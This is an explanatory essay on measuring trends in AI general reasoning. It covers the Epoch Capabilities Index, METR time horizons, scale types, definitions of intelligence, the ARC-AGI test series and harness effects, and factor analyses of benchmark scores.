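# Measuring general reasoning in AI systems as a trend over time

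## What a trend line in reasoning ability has to show

Researchers test the reasoning of AI systems by giving them problems in mathematics, science, programming or logic and counting the right answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a rule for scoring them. Once many models have taken the same benchmark, anyone can plot each model's score against its release date and draw a line through the best results. People use that line to judge how fast AI reasoning is improving and whether the pace is changing. Both judgments depend on what an increase on the vertical axis means, and two widely cited charts give very different impressions of this.

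One chart shows the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single capability scale. The research organisation Epoch AI fits straight lines to the leading models' scores. The line rises 6 points a year for conventional language models, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023, and 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and first appeared in September 2024. The other chart, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fits the models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line does.

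Time horizons and the ECI give very different impressions of the progress between two Anthropic models released about ten weeks apart. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of about five hours and its successor, Opus 4.6, about twelve. Measured in hours, that gain of about seven is larger than all the progress in AI before it. On the ECI, the same step is 5 points, from 150 to 155, or about a fifth of the 24 points gained in the two years and eight months between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

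The time-horizon and ECI charts conflict less than they seem to, because they show roughly the same trend on different vertical scales. Plotting the logarithm of the time horizon gives every doubling the same height, which turns the exponential curve into a straight line. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that the logarithm of METR's horizon was highly correlated with the ECI until the best models became too capable for METR's tasks.

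A single index measures general reasoning only approximately. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are level on the ECI, at 150.00 and 149.97, but METR lists a time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, less than half of Opus 4.5's. METR has enlarged its task suite over time, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large for two models with nearly the same ECI score.

The straight line is right if each ECI point stands for the same gain in ability, and the exponential is right if each extra hour does. Neither is guaranteed, because the unit of each scale was a design choice.

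### How the line comes about

The frontier is the best performance any model has reached by a given date, so it can stay level but cannot fall. In the ECI data of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, leads with 162.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 followed in July with 161.1 and 161.6, which did not raise the frontier. Epoch AI's dataset holds well over a hundred models, but only 23 determine its two trend lines. These are the 13 reasoning models and 10 other models that led their category when they were released.

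A trend line is the line that passes closest to those points. Its slope gives the gain per year, and extending it gives a forecast. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models reaches about 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% range of 166 to 176 for the next model at the frontier.

A trend line has two weaknesses regardless of its units. First, the scores are estimates. Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which easily includes the scores of the two July models, so even the order at the top is uncertain. Second, a chart can show only models that someone has tested. METR warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it had no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

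### Three questions and the scales they need

People use a trend line to answer three questions: which model is better, how much better it is, and whether the pace of improvement is changing. Each question requires the numbers to have different properties, but the questions are easy to confuse because one chart seems to answer all three.

An ordinal scale is enough to say which model is better. Finishing places in a race, for example, give the order of the runners but not the gaps between them, so the winner may have been ahead by a tenth of a second or a full minute. Any relabelling that keeps the order, such as 1, 10, 500 in place of 1, 2, 3, carries the same information.

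Saying how much better one system is than another requires an interval scale, on which equal differences in number mean equal differences in the thing measured. Temperature in Celsius is the usual example. Going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30, and this stays true after conversion to Fahrenheit. But Celsius has no natural zero. Its zero was set at the freezing point of water for convenience, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

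The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale. It starts from the lowest possible temperature, so multiples are meaningful as well as differences. An increase from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is an increase from 283 to 293 kelvins, or about 3.5%. Calling one model "twice as capable" as another, or saying that ability itself grows by a fixed percentage each year, assumes a ratio scale of ability. The ECI is not a ratio scale because its zero is set by convention, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than a model at 130.

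Measuring pace requires an interval scale but no true zero, even though the answers are often multiples. Pace is a difference divided by a time, and the zero point cancels when one reading is subtracted from another. If a room warms by 4 degrees in one hour and 8 in the next, it warms twice as fast in the second hour, whether the degrees are Celsius or Fahrenheit. The comparison would be invalid if the size of a degree changed between the two hours.

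Most claims that progress is accelerating are weak because they depend on the unit used to measure ability. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon by 40% in October of that year. The 40% presumably describes faster doubling, since even steady doubling adds more hours each year. Measured in hours, progress would count as accelerating since 2019, whereas measured in doublings it would be steady until a single change.

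Other measures give different multiples. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the error OpenAI's base models make in predicting unseen text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. METR also examined Anthropic from the inside and, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded that capabilities there are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). These figures do not directly contradict one another, since they cover different periods and models.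 But each compares an earlier rate with a later one, and the comparison holds for ability only if a step on the measure's scale represented the same gain in ability in both periods.

### From score to property to concern

People care about a benchmark score because it is supposed to reflect a property that bears on something important. The score on a written driving test, for example, reflects knowledge of the rules of the road, which bears on how safely a person drives. A learner who scores 48 out of 50 is probably a safer driver than one who scores 30, but the 18-mark difference does not measure how much safer.

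The AI charts rely on the same steps from data to property to concern. METR's data are successes and failures on software tasks, the property is skill at long pieces of technical work, and the concern may be whether AI will replace programmers or speed up AI research. The inference from each step to the next can be weak, and a weak inference undermines an estimated rate of improvement much more than a ranking of systems.

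Ranking models by ability requires only that higher scores go with higher ability, but measuring the rate of progress requires the relation between score and ability to be close to a straight line over the whole range. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 20, 40, 60 and 80 in four successive years. If ability equals the square of the score, it rises from 400 to 1,600, 3,600 and 6,400. The yearly gains are 1,200, 2,000 and 2,800, so progress is speeding up. If ability equals the square root of the score, the gains are about 1.9, 1.4 and 1.2, so progress is slowing down. The ranking of the four models is the same in both cases.

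METR's data contain such a bend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how human working time converts into difficulty for an AI. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that tasks in that range that take people longer are not much harder for models. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A model with a 30-minute horizon is still ahead of one with a 3-minute horizon, but even a chart of doublings would have overstated the pace of improvement while frontier models' horizons were in the flat range.

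Some errors do not affect the measured growth rate. If every human time in METR's data were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too long by the same factor, and the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, measured this effect by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole analysis. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error that grows with task difficulty could still make the doubling time wrong. For example, if METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger human testers, the times for hard tasks are too short relative to those for easy ones. ErnestScribbler could not test for that and has asked METR for the data.

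The second link, from property to concern, looks weaker than the first. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. METR reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Its November 2026 update added more open-ended tasks, including one that required models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that top the ECI, met the standard expected of an employee.

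A constant gap between performance on benchmarks and on real work would lower the curve without changing its growth rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is widening. If so, the benchmark trend overstates the speed of progress in actual research work as well as its level. Naam finds that, at 80% reliability, the horizons people infer from the two charts are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this difference may come from the conversion, because Naam compares the internal figures with horizons estimated from ECI scores.

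### Who relies on these lines

Forecasters extend these trend lines into the future. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. By early March, after Opus 4.6's time horizon was estimated at twelve hours, Cotra called the forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. The 95% interval on that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, from about Opus 4.5's time horizon to well above the forecast's 80th percentile. METR has since marked readings above 16 hours as unreliable, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A forecast of the time horizon itself requires only that the curve continue, but the problem with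 units arises when someone translates "24 hours" into what AI will be able to do.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on prediction error and other measurements, and hold back from crossing each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Checking whether a model has crossed a limit requires less of a scale than measuring a growth rate does. The scale only has to rank models in the right order, provided the same reading means the same ability from year to year and company to company. Choosing how far apart to set successive limits is harder, because each step on the scale then has to represent the same increase in ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that prediction error is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis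 for a limit. One is that developers measure it before the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same prediction error may end up with quite different abilities.

Other proposals are meant for governments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers them, and the public, figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already require companies to pace frontier development. The first of its four options is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. Neither chart can show these internal models, because they have no release date.

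## What "general reasoning" means and how tests try to capture it

Reasoning is working out something new from what one already knows, and it is general if it also works on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Most researchers would accept this loose definition, but they disagree about which abilities an exact one should include and whether it should take practice and expense into account. A system can therefore improve a great deal under one definition and hardly at all under another.

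### Three definitions of intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment can be any computer program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, from a number-guessing game to a simulated city. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

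where the sum runs over every possible environment μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20.

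Any gain in reward counts as improvement, but nobody can calculate the total because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The weights also make the formula a poor measure of the progress people usually ask about. A realistic software project needs such a long description that its weight is almost zero, so a model that went from failing at such projects to mastering them would barely raise its total.

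In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, since developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough practice data or built-in rules. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. The definition accounts for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much it practised (its experience) and how far the tasks differ from that practice (their generalisation difficulty). With some weights left out, the formula divides each task's generalisation difficulty by the sum of priors and experience, then averages over the tasks. If two systems start with the same knowledge and learn a card game equally well, one in 10 games and the other in 10,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

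*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of data on which test scores correlate. Ten broad abilities each contribute up to 10 points to a score out of 100.

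| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

On-the-spot reasoning covers deduction, finding rules from examples, planning, inferring what other people think, and adapting to feedback. It made the largest single gain, 7 of the 30 points, but vision and hearing together added 10. Gains in an ability raise the score only until it reaches the adult level. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not add a point. Reasoning can add only 3 more points. A trend line through the totals would therefore follow reasoning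 only loosely.

Suppose a system has memorised the solution to every existing problem and can do nothing else. On those problems, it would score as well under Legg and Hutter's formula as a system that works each solution out, because the formula counts rewards regardless of how the agent earned them. It would get no credit under Chollet's definition, because a problem whose answer it has stored has no generalisation difficulty, and it fails on anything new. Its score under Hendrycks and colleagues' framework would depend on the examiner. They define on-the-spot reasoning as solving problems that learned habits alone cannot solve, but their framework specifies kinds of task and leaves the choice of questions open. An examiner who used published questions would give the system full marks, but a careful examiner could avoid this by writing new ones.

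A second imaginary system solves every new puzzle but needs a month and a million dollars for each one. Legg and Hutter's formula gives it full marks, because the formula doesn't penalise long computation unless the environment itself penalises delay. Chollet's 2019 formula penalises practice and built-in knowledge but not computation, so the system does well if it needs few examples. On the ten-ability profile, it would lose the points for speed and perhaps a few for fluency. None of the three definitions penalises the expense much, though it matters to anyone who wants to know what AI will change in practice.

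### When a reasoning test measures something else

A test's construct is the property its designers want to measure, and construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects that property. But scores on reasoning tests can easily reflect knowledge. A question about compound interest tests reasoning only in people who know what compound interest is, and a model trained on the same question may answer it without reasoning.

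Scores can also reflect how well the test-taker reads the material. A person sees a puzzle as a coloured picture, whereas a language model may receive it as thousands of numbers and fail because it loses track of which cells are next to each other. Scores can depend on persistence too. A program that tries a million answers may find the right one without understanding the problem, and a person who gives up after five minutes might have reasoned it out in ten.

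A rising score on a reasoning test does not necessarily mean that reasoning has improved at the same rate, because models' knowledge, ability to read images and available computing power have all grown over the years.

### Puzzles that nobody can prepare for

Chollet released a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. It began the most sustained attempt to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Each task usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple task, the rule might be that objects fall down. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell is one of ten colours. The test-taker gets two attempts.

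The ARC-AGI benchmark is designed to remove the influence of knowledge. Its tasks require only ideas that children acquire very early, such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each task follows a different rule, so practice on one should not help with the next. People find the tasks easy. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first two people to try the private tasks scored 97% and 98%. In a separate study of the public tasks, 99% were solved by at least one of ten online workers.

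Machines' scores rose slowly until early 2024, then quickly. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0%, and the winner of the first contest, in 2020, scored 20%. By early 2024 the best score was only about a third, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold over that period. Contest entries reached 55.5% in November 2024, mainly by adapting a model to each task during the test. A month later, a preview of o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 76%, and 88% with far more computing.

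The long period of flat scores is good evidence that ARC-AGI-1 did not simply measure knowledge, because models' knowledge grew enormously during those years. But *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the entries to the 2020 contest together solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly by searching through huge numbers of short programs. About half of the test could therefore be solved by a method that bears little resemblance to what its designers mean by reasoning.

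The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. It keeps the coloured grids but makes search harder by combining several rules in one task. In one example, the solver must crop the picture to a framed rectangle, resize the coloured objects and place each one in the hole that matches its shape. In other tasks, each step depends on the result of the previous one, or the rule changes with the context. ARC-AGI-1 tasks took people about 30 seconds on average. The designers have published two averages for ARC-AGI-2, 2.7 minutes and about 5 minutes.

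The designers tested candidate tasks on 407 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people solved. People succeeded in 75% of their attempts at the final tasks. In May 2025 no AI system scored above 3%, and the designers treat anything below 5% as noise. The winner of that year's contest reached 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private tasks in the 2026 contest, and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%.

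These scores may reflect more preparation than the designers intended. Reasoning models can generate millions of puzzles in the style of the test, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful attempts. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports evidence that at least one leading model had seen a lot of ARC material. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids written as numbers. The prompt neither named the test nor explained which number stood for which colour, but the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This does not prove that Google trained the model for the test, and the foundation acknowledges that the exposure may have been incidental.

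Faisal also mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. That is higher than the previous year's winning score, though the two scores come from different sets of tasks. Because the model is so small, it is probably good at ARC puzzles in particular, rather than better at general reasoning than the leading models of early 2025, all of which scored 3% or less.

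### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with short games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few controls, but isn't told the rules or the goal. It has to experiment to learn what its actions do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. To make it difficult to prepare for the test, the designers published only 25 games and kept another 110 private. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

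The score for each completed level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the system's number, squared, with a cap on performance above the human level. Later levels have more weight, and an uncompleted level scores zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. The memoriser would do badly at games it had never seen, while the million-dollar puzzle solver could do very well.

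Because the score squares the ratio of human actions to system actions, steady gains in efficiency would look slow at first and then much faster. A system that needs four times as many actions as the human baseline scores about 6% on a level, one that needs twice as many scores 25%, and one that matches the baseline scores 100%. The first halving of the action count therefore adds 19 points, and the second adds 75.

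The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. The baseline for each level is a typical performance among only the people who finished that level, so an average member of the public would score below 100%. Some players probably failed because they gave up early. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, although players had about 20 minutes, and the foundation discarded sessions in which people skipped quickly between games to find easy ones.

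At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best verified result in July, at 7.78%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how the foundation ran the test.

### Memory, input format and budget

The two Astra scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines what the model sees and remembers and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both. The standard harness is the same for every developer, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

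OpenAI had raised the issue in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company's researchers said they were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had proved a longstanding conjecture in mathematics, did so badly at simple puzzle games. Retaining its reasoning and condensing its history tripled the score. In one game, where no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions, Sol now completed all six levels.

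OpenAI has a good case about the level of ability. Human players remember what they were thinking a move ago, so a harness that discards the model's reasoning makes the comparison with people less fair. Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's harness even at the lowest reasoning setting, "none", which suggests memory was a bigger obstacle than reasoning effort. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes, and that using the same harness for every model allows a fair comparison between developers.

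For a trend, using the same harness throughout matters more than choosing the ideal one. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. Some of that rise may not come from better reasoning. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes were unusually precise and dense, in a shorthand the model made up for each game, and better notes can raise scores on the standard harness. Hendrycks and colleagues would count some of this as memory, which their profile scores separately from reasoning.

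By December, according to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8%, a gap of about 20 points between those two. With their developers' harnesses, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%, which reduced the gap to 2.5 points.

The objection about input format is that models may fail because they cannot read the grids. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper rejects this, citing results from a harness built at Duke University. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, so the paper concludes that the model could read the game all along. That conclusion seems too strong, because the harness lets the model run code on its record of the game, and code can pick out objects in a grid that the model might misread unaided. In a second game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with and without the harness,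 which doesn't show whether it failed at reading or at reasoning.

Zeng and colleagues treat reading the grid as a separate problem. Their harness, Schema, has the model first turn the raw cells into objects and then write the rules of the game as a program. They report about 99% on the public games using Claude models with unchanged weights. This figure is not comparable with the official ones, because the public games are easier and Schema reran the games on which it did badly and kept the better result. The result still makes it plausible that a good part of the early failure came from how models handled the input, but it cannot separate the effect of reading the grid from that of finding the rules.

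A larger computing budget can also raise a score without any change in the model. Chollet and colleagues estimated in 2024 that one published method would reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1 if it tried about 100 million programs per task. They concluded that a score now reflects both a method and its computing budget, rather than the method alone. But higher spending does not explain the difference between Astra's two results, because the 99.9% run cost about $19,000, less than the roughly $26,000 spent on the 62.7% run.

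Good engineering can also take the place of a better model. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built contest entries around a freely available model that ran without internet access on limited hardware. They scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the contest's public leaderboards. Frieder credits many separate design and training choices rather than a single breakthrough. The foundation keeps results from specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard because they partly measure the engineers' intelligence.

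### Three short curves

ARC-AGI has run since 2019, but it does not provide a seven-year trend.

| Version | Release | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 88% (o3 preview, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 91% (contest winner, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 81% (Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026) |

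Scores drop back to near zero on each new version of ARC-AGI because the test has changed. The public release of o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in the same month. If enough systems had clearly different scores on both versions, their results could be used to convert one scale into the other. But the systems that Chollet and colleagues tested in May 2025 ranged from 17% to 56% on the first version and only from 0.9% to 3% on the second, and the differences on the second are all within the noise.

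The time each version lasted does not measure the pace of progress either. Top scores took about five years to reach 80% on ARC-AGI-1, less than two on ARC-AGI-2 and under nine months on ARC-AGI-3. Some of this difference may reflect faster progress, but the three tests measure different skills, the designers chose how hard to make each one, and far more people now work on them. The 2020 contest attracted 913 teams, and the two 2026 contests attracted 8,466.

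The foundation has good reasons for replacing its tests. It aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and a test that the best systems have nearly mastered cannot do that. Tests also become less reliable with reuse. Four contests used the same 100 private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and gave participants an estimated 10,000 scores as feedback, each of which could reveal a little about the hidden tasks. ARC-AGI-1 also could not distinguish between able people, because they could solve nearly all of its tasks.

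The same policy makes the series unsuitable for measuring long-run progress. The foundation wants every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", a phrase that recurs in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). As long as designers can find tasks that current models fail, the first scores on a new version will be low however capable the models have become. A low starting score therefore shows that a gap remains between humans and AI, but not how much AI has improved since the previous version.

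High scores are similarly limited as evidence of general reasoning. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones.

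## Whether one number can stand for many abilities

An index that combines many benchmarks depends less on the quirks of one test than the ARC-AGI scores do. But a single number can summarise several abilities only if they rise and fall together, and across language models they largely do. Epoch AI compared more than a dozen benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other fields, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

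*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compiles scores for 39 language models released from 2019 to 2025. The table shows some of the strongest and weakest correlations between benchmarks.

| Pair of benchmarks | What they test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU | Difficult puzzles; exam questions in many subjects | 0.96 |
| BIG-Bench Hard and GSM8K | Difficult puzzles; school arithmetic problems | 0.96 |
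| WinoGrande and MATH | Working out what a pronoun refers to; competition mathematics | 0.42 |
| HumanEval and MMLU-Pro | Writing short programs; harder exam questions | 0.04 |

The last figure may be a fluke, since some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common.

People show a similar pattern. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, explains why.

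### From many scores to one dimension

Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. It usually begins by giving every benchmark the same spread, so that none dominates. If each pair among k benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component captures this share of the variation:

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

For five unrelated benchmarks, the first principal component explains 20% of the variance in standardized scores. That share rises to 60% if every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, and to 92% if every pair has a correlation of 0.9. A share of 60% is less impressive than it sounds, because at a correlation of 0.5 one benchmark accounts for only a quarter of the variation in another.

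Factor analysis is a related method that first excludes variation specific to each benchmark, such as that caused by confusing instructions. Its percentages are shares of the variation that the benchmarks have in common, so they are not directly comparable with those from principal components.

Researchers have applied both methods to language models. Kearns (2025) analysed freely available models on tasks from BIG-Bench Hard in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, which also describes an earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) both used scores from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests of leading models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used the data behind the ECI.

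| Study | Models | Tests | Share captured by the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of all variation |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variation |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% of all variation |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% of all variation, 75% of shared variation |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of all variation |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half of all variation |

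For comparison, the first component of human test scores typically captures 40% to 60% of the variance. The six results are less independent than they look, because Ilić and Gignac drew on the same public leaderboard as Kearns, and Zhu counted some models more than once, at different reasoning settings. Still, every analysis found one dimension far larger than the rest.

Zhu tested how well an index predicts a benchmark that it leaves out, using four benchmarks that imitate paid work or long tasks with software tools. A plain average of the other eleven scores accounted for 77% of the differences between models, while three separate factors accounted for 81%. This small advantage disappeared when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods.

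Epoch AI found signs of a second dimension, though it was only just distinguishable from chance. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and completing long tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the bottom five were all from OpenAI. The profile reflected what Anthropic was working on at the time and was not permanent. In November 2026 Claude produced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

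### Release dates and model size

Comparing models that differ widely in overall capability makes abilities look more closely connected than they are. Among children aged 5 to 15, reading and running speed would be strongly correlated because older children are better at both, but the correlation might vanish among ten-year-olds. Epoch AI warns of the same effect in its own data, because a model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any benchmark.

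Krakauer corrected for release date by measuring how far each model scored above or below what was expected for its date. This lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%. A similar correction to Zhu's data lowered the first factor's share of shared variation from 75% to 60%, but the 95% interval for the reduction runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the true reduction could be zero. A large common dimension probably remains among models of the same age.

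Later models are better at many things, and a trend line is supposed to record that improvement, so the correction does not show that the rest was an illusion. But it does make the past a weaker guide to the future. If abilities have risen together mainly because each generation of models was better at everything, they may stop rising together once developers start to specialise.

Krakauer argues that this is already happening. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The evidence is thin because the earlier group has only eight models and the later one four. With four models and four benchmarks, even random scores would typically produce a first component that captured more than half of the variation.

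Kearns makes a different objection, that the common factor is a stand-in for model size. Larger models do better on most tasks, so a statistical method may produce a factor that reflects size, even without data on size, and that factor may be mistaken for an ability. In Kearns's data, a factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation rose with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Correcting for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

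Kearns then fitted a model that includes size and assumes an S-shaped relation between ability and score. The dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first was strongest on simple tasks such as counting objects, the second on tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third on keeping track of objects as they change places.

Kearns concludes that the single factor was illusory, but including size in the analysis cannot be what split it. The S-shaped model gave nearly the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, when Kearns left size out. The change seems to come from the assumed shape of the curve. This is worrying for anyone who wants to count abilities, because the same scores can yield one dominant dimension or three, depending on how the analyst converts them into ability.

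### General ability, or reasoning in particular

A dominant dimension may reflect something other than reasoning. To show that a set of tests measures a particular ability, researchers check that the tests correlate with one another (convergent validity) and correlate less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). AI benchmarks show convergent validity much more clearly than discriminant validity. In Epoch AI's comparison, the median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. An index of reasoning benchmarks would therefore look much like an index of other benchmarks.

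What the common factor measures also depends on the choice of tests. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on six kinds of creative task and found that a single factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation. The factor remained after the analysis removed differences in fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so reasoning alone does not explain it. It was as strong as the factor found in science and coding tests.

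A common factor also doesn't have to be a cause. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy that improves performance on every test. Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations would arise if each test drew on a different but overlapping mixture of many small abilities. In a later theory, mutualism, abilities help one another to develop, as reading helps a child learn history. In both cases g is a useful summary, much as a share index summarises a stock market without driving the prices.

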